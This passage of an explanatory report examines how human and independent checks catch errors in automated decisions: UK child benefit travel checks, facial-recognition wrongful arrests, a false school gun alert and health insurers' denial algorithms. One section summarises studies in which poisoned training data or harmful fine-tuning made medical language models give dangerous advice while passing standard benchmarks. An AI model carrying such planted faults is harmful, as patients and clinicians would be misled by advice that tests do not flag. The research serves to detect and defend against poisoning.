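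The travel data were still useful. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, and roughly two in five people on the list were found ineligible, far more than in a random selection. That is a good reason to question the people on the list, but they should have a chance to answer before their payments are stopped. The two-in-five figure may also be too high, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond, and some of them may have been eligible. According to The Detail, about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal.

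When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it put the PAYE check back at the beginning and gave families at least a month to reply before suspending payments. It added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, excluded people who had travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland, and screened out cases in which the child was born after the absence. That last check requires only a comparison of two dates. At first HMRC opened just 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how each one was handled.

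By late July, according to Marks, almost half of the roughly 650 cases HMRC had closed since the restart were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. This is encouraging but provisional, because most of the almost 4,100 cases HMRC had opened had yet to be closed. Early results from the first rollout were misleading. Only 8% of closed cases were ineligible in December 2025, but the figure reached 41% by February because HMRC confirmed most eligible families quickly and took longer over the rest.

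### False data in medical models

Neither scheme used machine learning. MiDAS applied programmed rules to claims, and the child benefit scheme matched one set of records with another. Machine learning systems have the same problem, because it does not depend on how the software reaches its answer. A neural network that receives another woman's wages as Anna's has no more information about Anna's actual wages than a fixed rule would.

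Machine learning creates a second way for corrupt data to affect decisions. Engineers train a model on many past examples, and false examples can change how it treats everybody, including people whose own records are correct. Some of the clearest experiments on this are in medicine.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements, by 4.8% according to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, but they did as well as uncorrupted models on the standard medical tests.

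Much larger effects are possible when someone corrupts the smaller set of examples used to adapt a finished model to a particular job, a step known as fine-tuning. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on either sound or deliberately harmful answers about real patients' notes. They then gave it other notes and asked for advice:

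| GPT-4o's advice | After sound examples | After harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a dangerous combination of drugs | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommended vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% |

The version that had learned to recommend dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2% on MedQA, a test based on medical exam questions, while the uncorrupted version scored 80.8%. On another test, PubMedQA, the scores were 61.2% and 67.7%. A hospital with only the corrupted version would have had no other scores for comparison, and neither test result would have shown that the drug recommendations were dangerous. The training was extreme because the corrupted version learned only from harmful examples. The harm increased with the share of such examples in the training set.

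Asking a model directly about a fact is not a reliable test either. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. A simple program then used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cities. It picked correctly 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points less often than it did with models trained the same way on true statements. In a run that trained the smallest model on less false text, 63 choices switched from the true capital to the false one. In 26 of those cases, the model still preferred the true capital when the researchers tested that fact directly. These results concern geography, not treatment decisions, but they suggest that testers should examine a medical model's recommendations as well as its knowledge.

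Training data can also deteriorate without an attacker. Hospitals increasingly use AI to draft notes, and developers may later train new models on those notes. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeated this cycle over four generations, training each model only on the previous model's text. Mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled radiology reports, and the models' rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%. This is a worst case, because real hospital records would still contain notes written by people. The researchers call for mandatory human oversight, but the remedy that worked in their experiments was mixing in real data and filtering out poor synthetic text.

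*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks to health systems, calls it impractical for experts to screen all the data before training because the datasets are so large. Developers also cannot rely on good data to offset the bad. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough to plant a hidden fault, regardless of the dataset's size.

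Alber and colleagues instead checked the models' output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, although nearly one in five alerts were for harmless content. The check worked because the false training text had not affected the graph.

### Why the check needs its own evidence

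The knowledge graph, the PAYE records and the appeals officer who telephoned the bakery all provided an independent check, and the knowledge graph did so without a person reading the output. The source of the evidence matters more for catching corrupt data than whether a human or a program examines it.

Suppose 10% of an agency's fraud flags are based on someone else's wages. A second reviewer who reads the same files won't be able to tell which ones. If the agency calls each employer to check the claimant's date of birth, and this catches nine out of ten mix-ups, only 1% of the original flags will still be based on the wrong person's wages. But if the employer's clerk searches by name alone, the clerk will confirm the original mistake. Similarly, two databases can contain the same error if both copied it from one employer's return.

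A check can also provide good evidence for only one conclusion. Recent wages from a British employer strongly suggest that a claimant is still in the country, but a lack of wages proves very little, since the claimant may be self-employed or caring for a baby. HMRC staff used the PAYE check sensibly, clearing people who had wages and asking the others questions.

The person under suspicion is often the best source, because they know whether they caught the flight, but they may also have a reason to lie. In the first rollout, HMRC sent many families a 14-page form with 73 questions and asked for medical letters and bank statements. An honest but busy parent might fail to complete all of this. HMRC later went to the other extreme and accepted a telephone call without documents. Records from a third party, such as an employer, avoid some of this difficulty where they exist.

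An independent check helps most before a decision takes effect. Michigan's claimants could bring evidence to a judge, and British parents could send in their bank statements, but by then they had lost money. If HMRC keeps paying while it checks, an extra month of child benefit for one child costs about £117, which it must try to recover if the family really has moved. But for an eligible family that depends on the payment, a month without it may mean unpaid bills.

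Agencies that cannot afford to check every case this way can still check a sample. If Michigan's investigators had fully re-examined a random sample of 100 of the computer's findings in early 2014, they would have reversed about 85, based on the rate the state eventually found. That would have taken a small team a few weeks. But a sample's results apply only to the process that was sampled. HMRC ran a careful pilot in which 61% of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, then changed the process before using it on more than six times as many people.

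## Surveillance: from a computer alert to a police stop or arrest

Facial recognition software can suggest to police who is in a picture of an unknown thief. A detective, a witness and a judge may each review the suggestion before police arrest anybody, but American police have still jailed people for months after wrong matches passed these checks.

### From a photograph to an arrest

A face search can lead to an arrest in six steps:

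1. An investigator chooses a still from security footage, known as the probe image.
2. Software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares it with the faces in a database, often of mug shots, and ranks the most similar people.
3. An officer or image examiner compares these candidates with the probe image by eye and may settle on one.
4. Police show a witness that person's photograph in a lineup, alongside photographs of people who are not under suspicion (fillers).
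5. An officer swears a statement asking a judge for a warrant. The judge decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed the crime.
6. Police make the arrest.

A human is therefore in the loop for every arrest, often several times over, although police sometimes skip the lineup.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how such a search led police to Christopher Gatlin, a father of four from St. Louis. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside the city. Months later, after other leads had failed, detective Matthew Shute uploaded a frame from a blurry video in which a hood and a surgical mask hid much of one attacker's face. The system's manual requires high-quality images. The software searched more than 250,000 mug shots and returned several names, including that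 of Gatlin, who had no apparent connection with the platform. Police had his photograph because of earlier arrests for traffic violations and for a burglary charge that prosecutors dropped.

In August 2021 officers showed Feldman six photographs. He remembered very little of the beating because it had injured his brain. He put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man, then said he was not sure which of the two it was. A detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman picked Gatlin, and the detective had him circle the photograph and sign it. Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint six days later, and they wrote in it only that Gatlin "has been identified".

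Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge watched body-camera footage of the lineup and immediately ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification. They dropped the charges the next month. Shute had told Gatlin's lawyer in court that he did not think these steps were a reliable way to identify a suspect.

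### Why a lookalike can pass every check

The detectives broke the usual rules for lineups, but a lineup that follows a face search can mislead even when police run it properly. A typical search returns the faces most similar to the probe image even if the culprit is not in the database, and in a large database the resemblance may be very close.

Suppose one person in 50,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a witness. A detective who finds a suspect through a tip or a licence plate would be very unlikely to pick one of those people. A search of 250,000 mug shots would find about five of them. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post that police who put such a lookalike in a lineup may effectively "trick" the witness, whether or not the police realise it.

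How much weight a witness's choice deserves depends on how much more often witnesses pick guilty suspects than innocent ones. In an invented example, witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time, and pick an innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do 8% of the time. The suspect is then 7.5 times as likely to be picked if guilty as if innocent. But witnesses might pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, in which case a guilty suspect is only 1.2 times as likely to be picked. If the suspect had a one-in-five chance of being guilty before the lineup, the witness's choice raises it to 65% in the ordinary case but only 23% in the lookalike case. A judge or jury who treats a lookalike lineup as an ordinary one could make an error of about this size.

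The officer's own comparison has the same weakness. The software, the officer and the witness can all correctly match the suspect's appearance to the picture with no other evidence that it shows the same person.

A resemblance can also seem better supported than it is as it passes between agencies. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. After someone made fraudulent withdrawals at banks in three Maryland counties, a bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition software. Police in the other two counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's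 investigation, which made one search by an unknown person look like an identification from an existing case.

Detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked similar. Williams had never been to Maryland, and her social media posts from the time showed Oklahoma locations. She spent six months in jail.

An independent check has to rely on something other than the face. Sometimes the same footage provides it. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect, and Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for the results of DNA and fingerprint tests from the scene, which pointed to someone else, according to Yu and Wessler. The town later paid Parks $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

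Even a correct face match can lead police to the wrong person if the picture is wrong. In July 2024 Miami police arrested Jason Vernau for cashing a fraudulent $36,000 check, and he spent three days in jail. The software had correctly identified him in the footage, but the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip. It showed Vernau cashing a legitimate $1,500 check at the same branch on the same day. Having experts review the match would not have caught the mistake, but checking the time stamp on the transaction would have.

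### How well people compare faces

People recognise friends easily even in poor photographs, which may make them overconfident about recognising strangers. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of candidates that a face recognition system had drawn from a database of passport photographs, and asked them to find the matching person. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better. Highly trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

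Practice alone probably did not help because passport officers rarely find out when they have approved a lookalike. Training does help, but trained examiners still make mistakes. In 2020 Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, partly because a trained examiner for the state of Michigan had picked him out of hundreds of photographs that the software returned. In a later deposition she said that she "loved" the match in his facial hair, lips and cheeks.

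Knowing what the software concluded can make a person's comparison less accurate. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and told some of them what a computer or another person had already decided. Their answers shifted towards that decision. The Washington Post also cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with prints that the computer had put at the top of its candidate list.

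These findings suggest hiding the ranking and the score until the examiner has made a judgment. There is some evidence that software and examiners work well together when they judge separately. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) had examiners and algorithms rate the same difficult pairs of faces separately, then averaged the ratings. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. But the examiners were not judging a suspect whom software had picked from a large database for resembling the culprit, so the result may not carry over to police searches.

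### The known wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler (2026) list 14 people whom American police wrongfully arrested between 2019 and 2025 after false face search matches. Most of them are Black. At least seven of the arrests followed a lineup that the face search had tainted. In four cases the suspect lived far from the crime scene, and police appear not to have checked whether the suspect could have been there. One of the four is Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

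The list leaves out Vernau, perhaps because the software identified him correctly. It also omits a Jacksonville father, whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Kentucky man whose lawsuit has become important for police nationwide. That brings the total to at least 17.

The Washington Post used police records to examine how officers make such arrests. Its reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 of the 40 were too sparse to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. One officer's report described an uncorroborated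 result as a "100% match".

These figures count departments, so a department is among the 15 whether it did this once or routinely. Some of the people it arrested may have been guilty. Departments that keep detailed records and hand them over may also be more careful than others, in which case the share of all departments that do this is higher than 15 out of 23.

A list of wrongful arrests also cannot show how often face searches go wrong, because nobody knows how many searches police run. Fourteen false arrests would be a much larger share of a thousand searches than of a million. Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 American police departments use its face-search software, but it does not publicly identify most of them. When the Post published its investigation, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose the use of facial recognition.

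The known cases probably understate the number of wrongful arrests. Most of the people wrongly arrested in these cases could show that they had been somewhere else or looked different from the suspect. Gatlin could not, since police first approached him eight months after the crime. He owes his freedom largely to a stubborn public defender. An innocent person with no alibi and a busier lawyer might plead guilty. But there is also no similar list of the crimes that face searches helped to solve. Federal investigators used the software to identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, then gathered phone location data, social media posts and other evidence, and obtained more than 1,200 convictions.

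In laboratory tests, the best software is almost perfect with clear photographs, but the Post found no independent test of its accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Federal testing in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. Searching a database of mug shots adds to the imbalance, because it can only return people police have arrested before, so heavily policed groups face more false matches.

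### Rules on corroboration

Many police departments already forbid officers to arrest someone based on a match alone. Under a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, a search result is not a positive identification, does not establish probable cause and "merely serves as an investigative lead". St. Louis had a similar policy that results should not be "the sole basis for any decision".

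Such a rule does not help much if a contaminated lineup counts as the second piece of evidence. Detectives in St. Louis could say they had a match and a witness. To settle Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that officers would collect independent evidence before seeking a warrant, so a lead from a face search plus a lineup is no longer enough there. Indiana has a similar protection in state law, according to Yu and Wessler.

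Their list includes three arrests by Detroit police before the settlement and none after it. The lack of later arrests could easily be luck, because at the earlier rate of three in about five years, Detroit would have had only about one more by the time they published the list.

A rule also needs somebody to enforce it. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes a complaint by Jason Killinger, whom a Reno officer arrested in 2023. The complaint says the officer later testified that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that there was none in Killinger's case.

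In November 2026 a federal court in Kentucky gave the requirement some constitutional force. Osorio had been jailed on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law.

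The Post had already found four cases in which Florence police arrested people after a face search without independent corroboration. One of those arrested pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor defended the practice, saying officers had to be able to use common sense.

The ruling lets the lawsuit go ahead but does not establish what Kilmer did, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling. It is also unclear how much corroboration the Constitution requires. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. After a face search, the victim had picked her photograph from a lineup. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's suit against the officer who prepared the warrant, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked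 probable cause. If judges accept such a lineup as corroboration, the principle in *Osorio* would protect people arrested on a match alone, but not people like Gatlin.

Judges can also act as a check before an arrest, when an officer applies for a warrant, but only if the officer tells them where the name came from. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that a judge would have refused the warrant for Osorio if Kilmer had given a full account. The *Ohio v. Tolbert Brief* (2026), filed by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) and others, makes a similar complaint about a search warrant in Ohio. According to NACDL's summary of the case, the detective wrote only that police had "received an identification" from an intelligence-sharing centre. In fact, a face search had returned photographs of several people.

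An officer may also leave out evidence that points away from the suspect. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that this happened to Robert Dillon, a Fort Myers man whom police arrested over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of Florida. According to the complaint, police had searched a database of licence plate readings, an independent check that indicated Dillon's vehicles were not in the county on the days around the incident. The complaint alleges that the officer omitted this result from the warrant application, along with the poor quality of the probe image and information that the suspect was supposedly a regular customer.

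New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in June 2026 that the state must disclose any use of facial recognition in criminal cases, as EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) reports. This should help defence lawyers challenge a false match sooner. Gatlin's lawyer learned of the search because the police report happened to mention it. But disclosure to a defendant comes after the arrest, so it can shorten a wrongful detention but not prevent it.

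### Live facial recognition in Britain

Police can also use the software to look for known people in a crowd. With live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past and the software compares their faces with a watchlist. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, officers nearby get an alert, compare the two images and decide whether to stop the person. The EU's AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition only in narrow circumstances.

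In the year to September 2025, cameras used by the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report*. The force counted 2,067 of these as correct and 10 as false, and made 962 arrests. By that count, about one alert in 200 was wrong, compared with eleven in twelve in the earlier base-rate example. This is mainly because London had one false alert for every 315,000 faces scanned, compared with one for every 1,000 in the example.

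Live systems have an advantage over a detective's search because they can give no alert when no face is similar enough. Police also know whom they are looking for and usually have a good photograph of that person. Above all, the person stopped can show the officer a driving licence, which is evidence of identity that does not depend on the resemblance.

When alerts are this accurate, by the earlier formula, a check reduces the number of errors only if officers are more than about 200 times as likely to dismiss a false alert as a correct one. An officer who just glances at two photographs is unlikely to distinguish them that reliably, but one who looks at identity documents may.

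Officers do not always accept such evidence readily. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people away from knife crime. Thompson told the BBC that officers held him for about 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and let him go only after he showed them a copy of his passport.

The police figures cannot include wanted people whom the cameras missed, and ten false alerts are too few to compare error rates between ethnic groups reliably. The figures also do not show how many of the 962 people police would have found anyway. Still, they are good evidence that face recognition can produce mostly correct alerts in practice, and they make it harder to blame the American arrests on bad software alone.

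### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

In one American case, people reviewed a false alert and correctly rejected it within about two minutes, but armed police came anyway. Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that looks for guns in images from thousands of security cameras. When it detects a possible gun, trained safety staff in the school system's central office validate or cancel the alert. Only a validated alert is supposed to lead to a call to the police. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only for information.

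On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with teammates, holding a bag of chips. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

- **7:04 pm:** Omnilert issued an alert.
- **7:05–7:06 pm:** Two senior school safety officials and a member of the county police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
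- **7:17 pm:** Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- **7:23 pm:** The first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen remembers about eight police cars. He told WMAR that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

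Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the cancellation had not stopped this. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone screen could make someone miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal tried to contact the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police reported the school grounds clear.

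The safety staff were effective reviewers in most respects, since they had the image and judged it quickly and correctly. But they lacked causal power, because cancelling the alert closed only the official route to the police, and the principal could still reach the precinct through the school's officer. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and any of them could have passed it on. The inspector general also noted that the schools lose control over an alert once the police are involved. By the time officers set out, they were responding to a report of an armed person, much as two Maryland counties had received Kimberlee Williams's name without being told that it came from software.

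The review still had some value. Omnilert has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. If the software had called the police by itself, the school system might have had many more incidents like this one.

The inspector general recommended that the schools reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that school executives and police train twice a year. The schools said they had trained principals before switching the system on, but could not produce attendance records. They accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators that November. More training may help, but a principal who believes a student has a gun is under great pressure, so it would be safer if a cancelled alert always opened with a prominent notice of the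 cancellation.

The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias, and noted that the software responds to objects and does not consider a person's race. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part. The finding does not fully rule this out, because software can make more errors with some groups even without information about race, as the federal tests of face recognition showed. A better test would compare how often the system raises false alerts for students of different races doing similar things.

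Allen and three teammates sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, sets out their allegations on its page *Omnilert Litigation*. No court has yet tested these allegations. The plaintiffs allege that Omnilert's human reviewers missed the error before the alert reached the schools, and that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the alert without checking whether it was still active. If so, people reviewed the image at least twice before the principal acted, and reached opposite conclusions.

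The students want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Their lawyers also recommend that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before sending officers. The Kenwood alert was cancelled at least eleven minutes before the principal's report, so with these changes a dispatcher could have found the cancellation.

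## Health insurance: algorithms that recommend ending or refusing care

A doctor who signs denials for an American health insurer can stop a wrong denial, unlike the staff at Kenwood High School, who judged the alert correctly but could not stop what followed. However, the doctor may never open the patient's file.

### From a request to an appeal

American insurers generally pay only for care that they consider medically necessary. They may decide this before treatment (prior authorisation), during a stay in a care facility, or after treatment, when the bill arrives. The usual steps are:

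1. A doctor or facility requests approval or submits a claim for payment.
2. Software compares the case with a list of accepted treatments for each diagnosis, or predicts from earlier patients how many days of care this one will need.
3. An employee approves the request or passes it to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer.
4. The medical director approves it or signs a denial.
5. The patient receives a letter and can appeal, eventually to somebody outside the company.

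Human judgement can be missing from the third step if staff are under pressure to follow the software's prediction, and from the fourth if doctors sign denials in bulk.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain, lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. Cheryl Dopke, a Cigna medical director, had signed the denial letter. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, she denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

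Cigna used a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Its software flagged bills for tests that were not on the company's list of accepted tests for the patient's illness, and Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Former employees told reporters that the doctors did not see patient records. "We literally click and submit," one said. Company documents show that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

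Speed made the denials worthwhile. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and a doctor both review, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small bills without question. In 2014, before adding a nerve test to the list, Cigna estimated that this would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At $200 per review, reviewing those claims individually would have cost more than paying them.

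Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment by automatically approving correctly coded claims for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Cigna pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care, although someone who has had to pay for one test may well skip the next.

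Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PXDX, acknowledged that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and defended the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny. He may be right about many of them, because reading the file will seldom change the decision if a test cannot detect the illness listed on the bill. The documents show how fast the doctors worked, but not how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

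Van Terheyden's appeal shows that opening the file is not always enough. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The Hospitalist reports that two other Cigna members sued the company in California, where insurers must review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. Cigna was still fighting a case over PXDX in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the industry.

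### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth faces a different accusation. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, typically after a hospital stay. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million patients in a database.

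Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth paid for his care from July 1 to July 20, then stopped because it judged further days of care medically unnecessary. Lokken had been receiving physical therapy for two and a half weeks. He appealed and lost, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care until he died a year later.

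In November 2023 the estates of Lokken and another patient, Dale Tetzloff, sued. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. The claim about the target comes from reporting by the health news site STAT, which Potter says drew on naviHealth's internal documents. One per cent of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could approve a longer stay for one patient but would need to offset it with shorter stays for others.

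UnitedHealth denies that the program decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient's records without relying on nH Predict. The company says the program helps families and facilities prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care, and coordinators have not used it for prior authorisation since May 2023.

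According to the same filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies, although they have the final say over the schedule. If the program predicts 15 days for one patient and 25 for another with similar injuries, the first may be reviewed earlier, and so could be denied earlier, even if the medical director who eventually reads the file never sees either number.

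Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The court must therefore decide whether the company kept its promise of human review, but need not decide whether Lokken needed more therapy.

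In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict's purpose and design, about the pay, evaluation and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, and about the work of its internal AI review board, but not the source code. These documents should be the best evidence yet on whether staff were free to disagree with the program. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to the program alone.

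No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. Under the schedule in Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs had until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and the case would be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may be pushed back, because in September the court gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

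### What appeals can reveal about errors

The lawsuit is best known for the allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and suggests that the figure describes the whole Medicare Advantage market. But even an accurate figure from the company's own records would cover only the denials that patients appealed. Patients are probably more likely to appeal when a denial is plainly wrong or their doctor supports them, so appealed denials are probably wrong more often than the rest.

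Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of those that reviewers reverse, and u the share of the other denials that reviewers would have reversed if patients had appealed. Then:

share of all denials that reviewers would reverse = ar + (1 − a)u

Potter gives figures for prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage in 2023. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and reviewers overturned more than 80% of those. Taking 80%, successful appeals account for 9.6% of all denials, and everything else depends on u, which the appeals data cannot supply:

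| Assumed value of u | Share of all denials that reviewers would reverse | Wrong denials that nobody appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 280,000 |
| 40% | 45% | 1.1 million |
| 80% | 80% | 2.3 million |

To find u, somebody has to re-examine denials that patients did not appeal. Michigan did this with its unemployment fraud findings and reversed 85% of those the computer had made alone, so a lack of appeals is poor evidence that decisions were right. In the best-known attempt in health insurance, the inspector general of the US health department had reviewers re-examine a random sample of prior-authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The inspector general reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80% or 90%, but if the same rate held in 2023, it would still amount to about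 400,000 of that year's 3.2 million denials. The 13% figure is weak evidence about nH Predict in particular, since the sample covered many insurers and did not include decisions to end a stay early.

A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake, either. The patient's doctor may send a document that the insurer had never received, or the insurer may decide that a case is not worth contesting. In their *Amended Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually does not contest appeals that reach a judge, so that no case gets far enough for a court to examine its practices. If that is true, reversals at that stage are weak evidence of error, which undercuts the plaintiffs' own 90% figure. The plaintiffs also allege that the company issues a new denial as soon as a patient wins, in which case one patient could account for several reversals.

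The share of denials that are wrong is also different from the program's error rate. If 1,000 predictions by nH Predict led to 100 denials, and 90 of those were wrong, the denials would have a 90% error rate, but only 9% of the predictions would have led to a wrongful denial.

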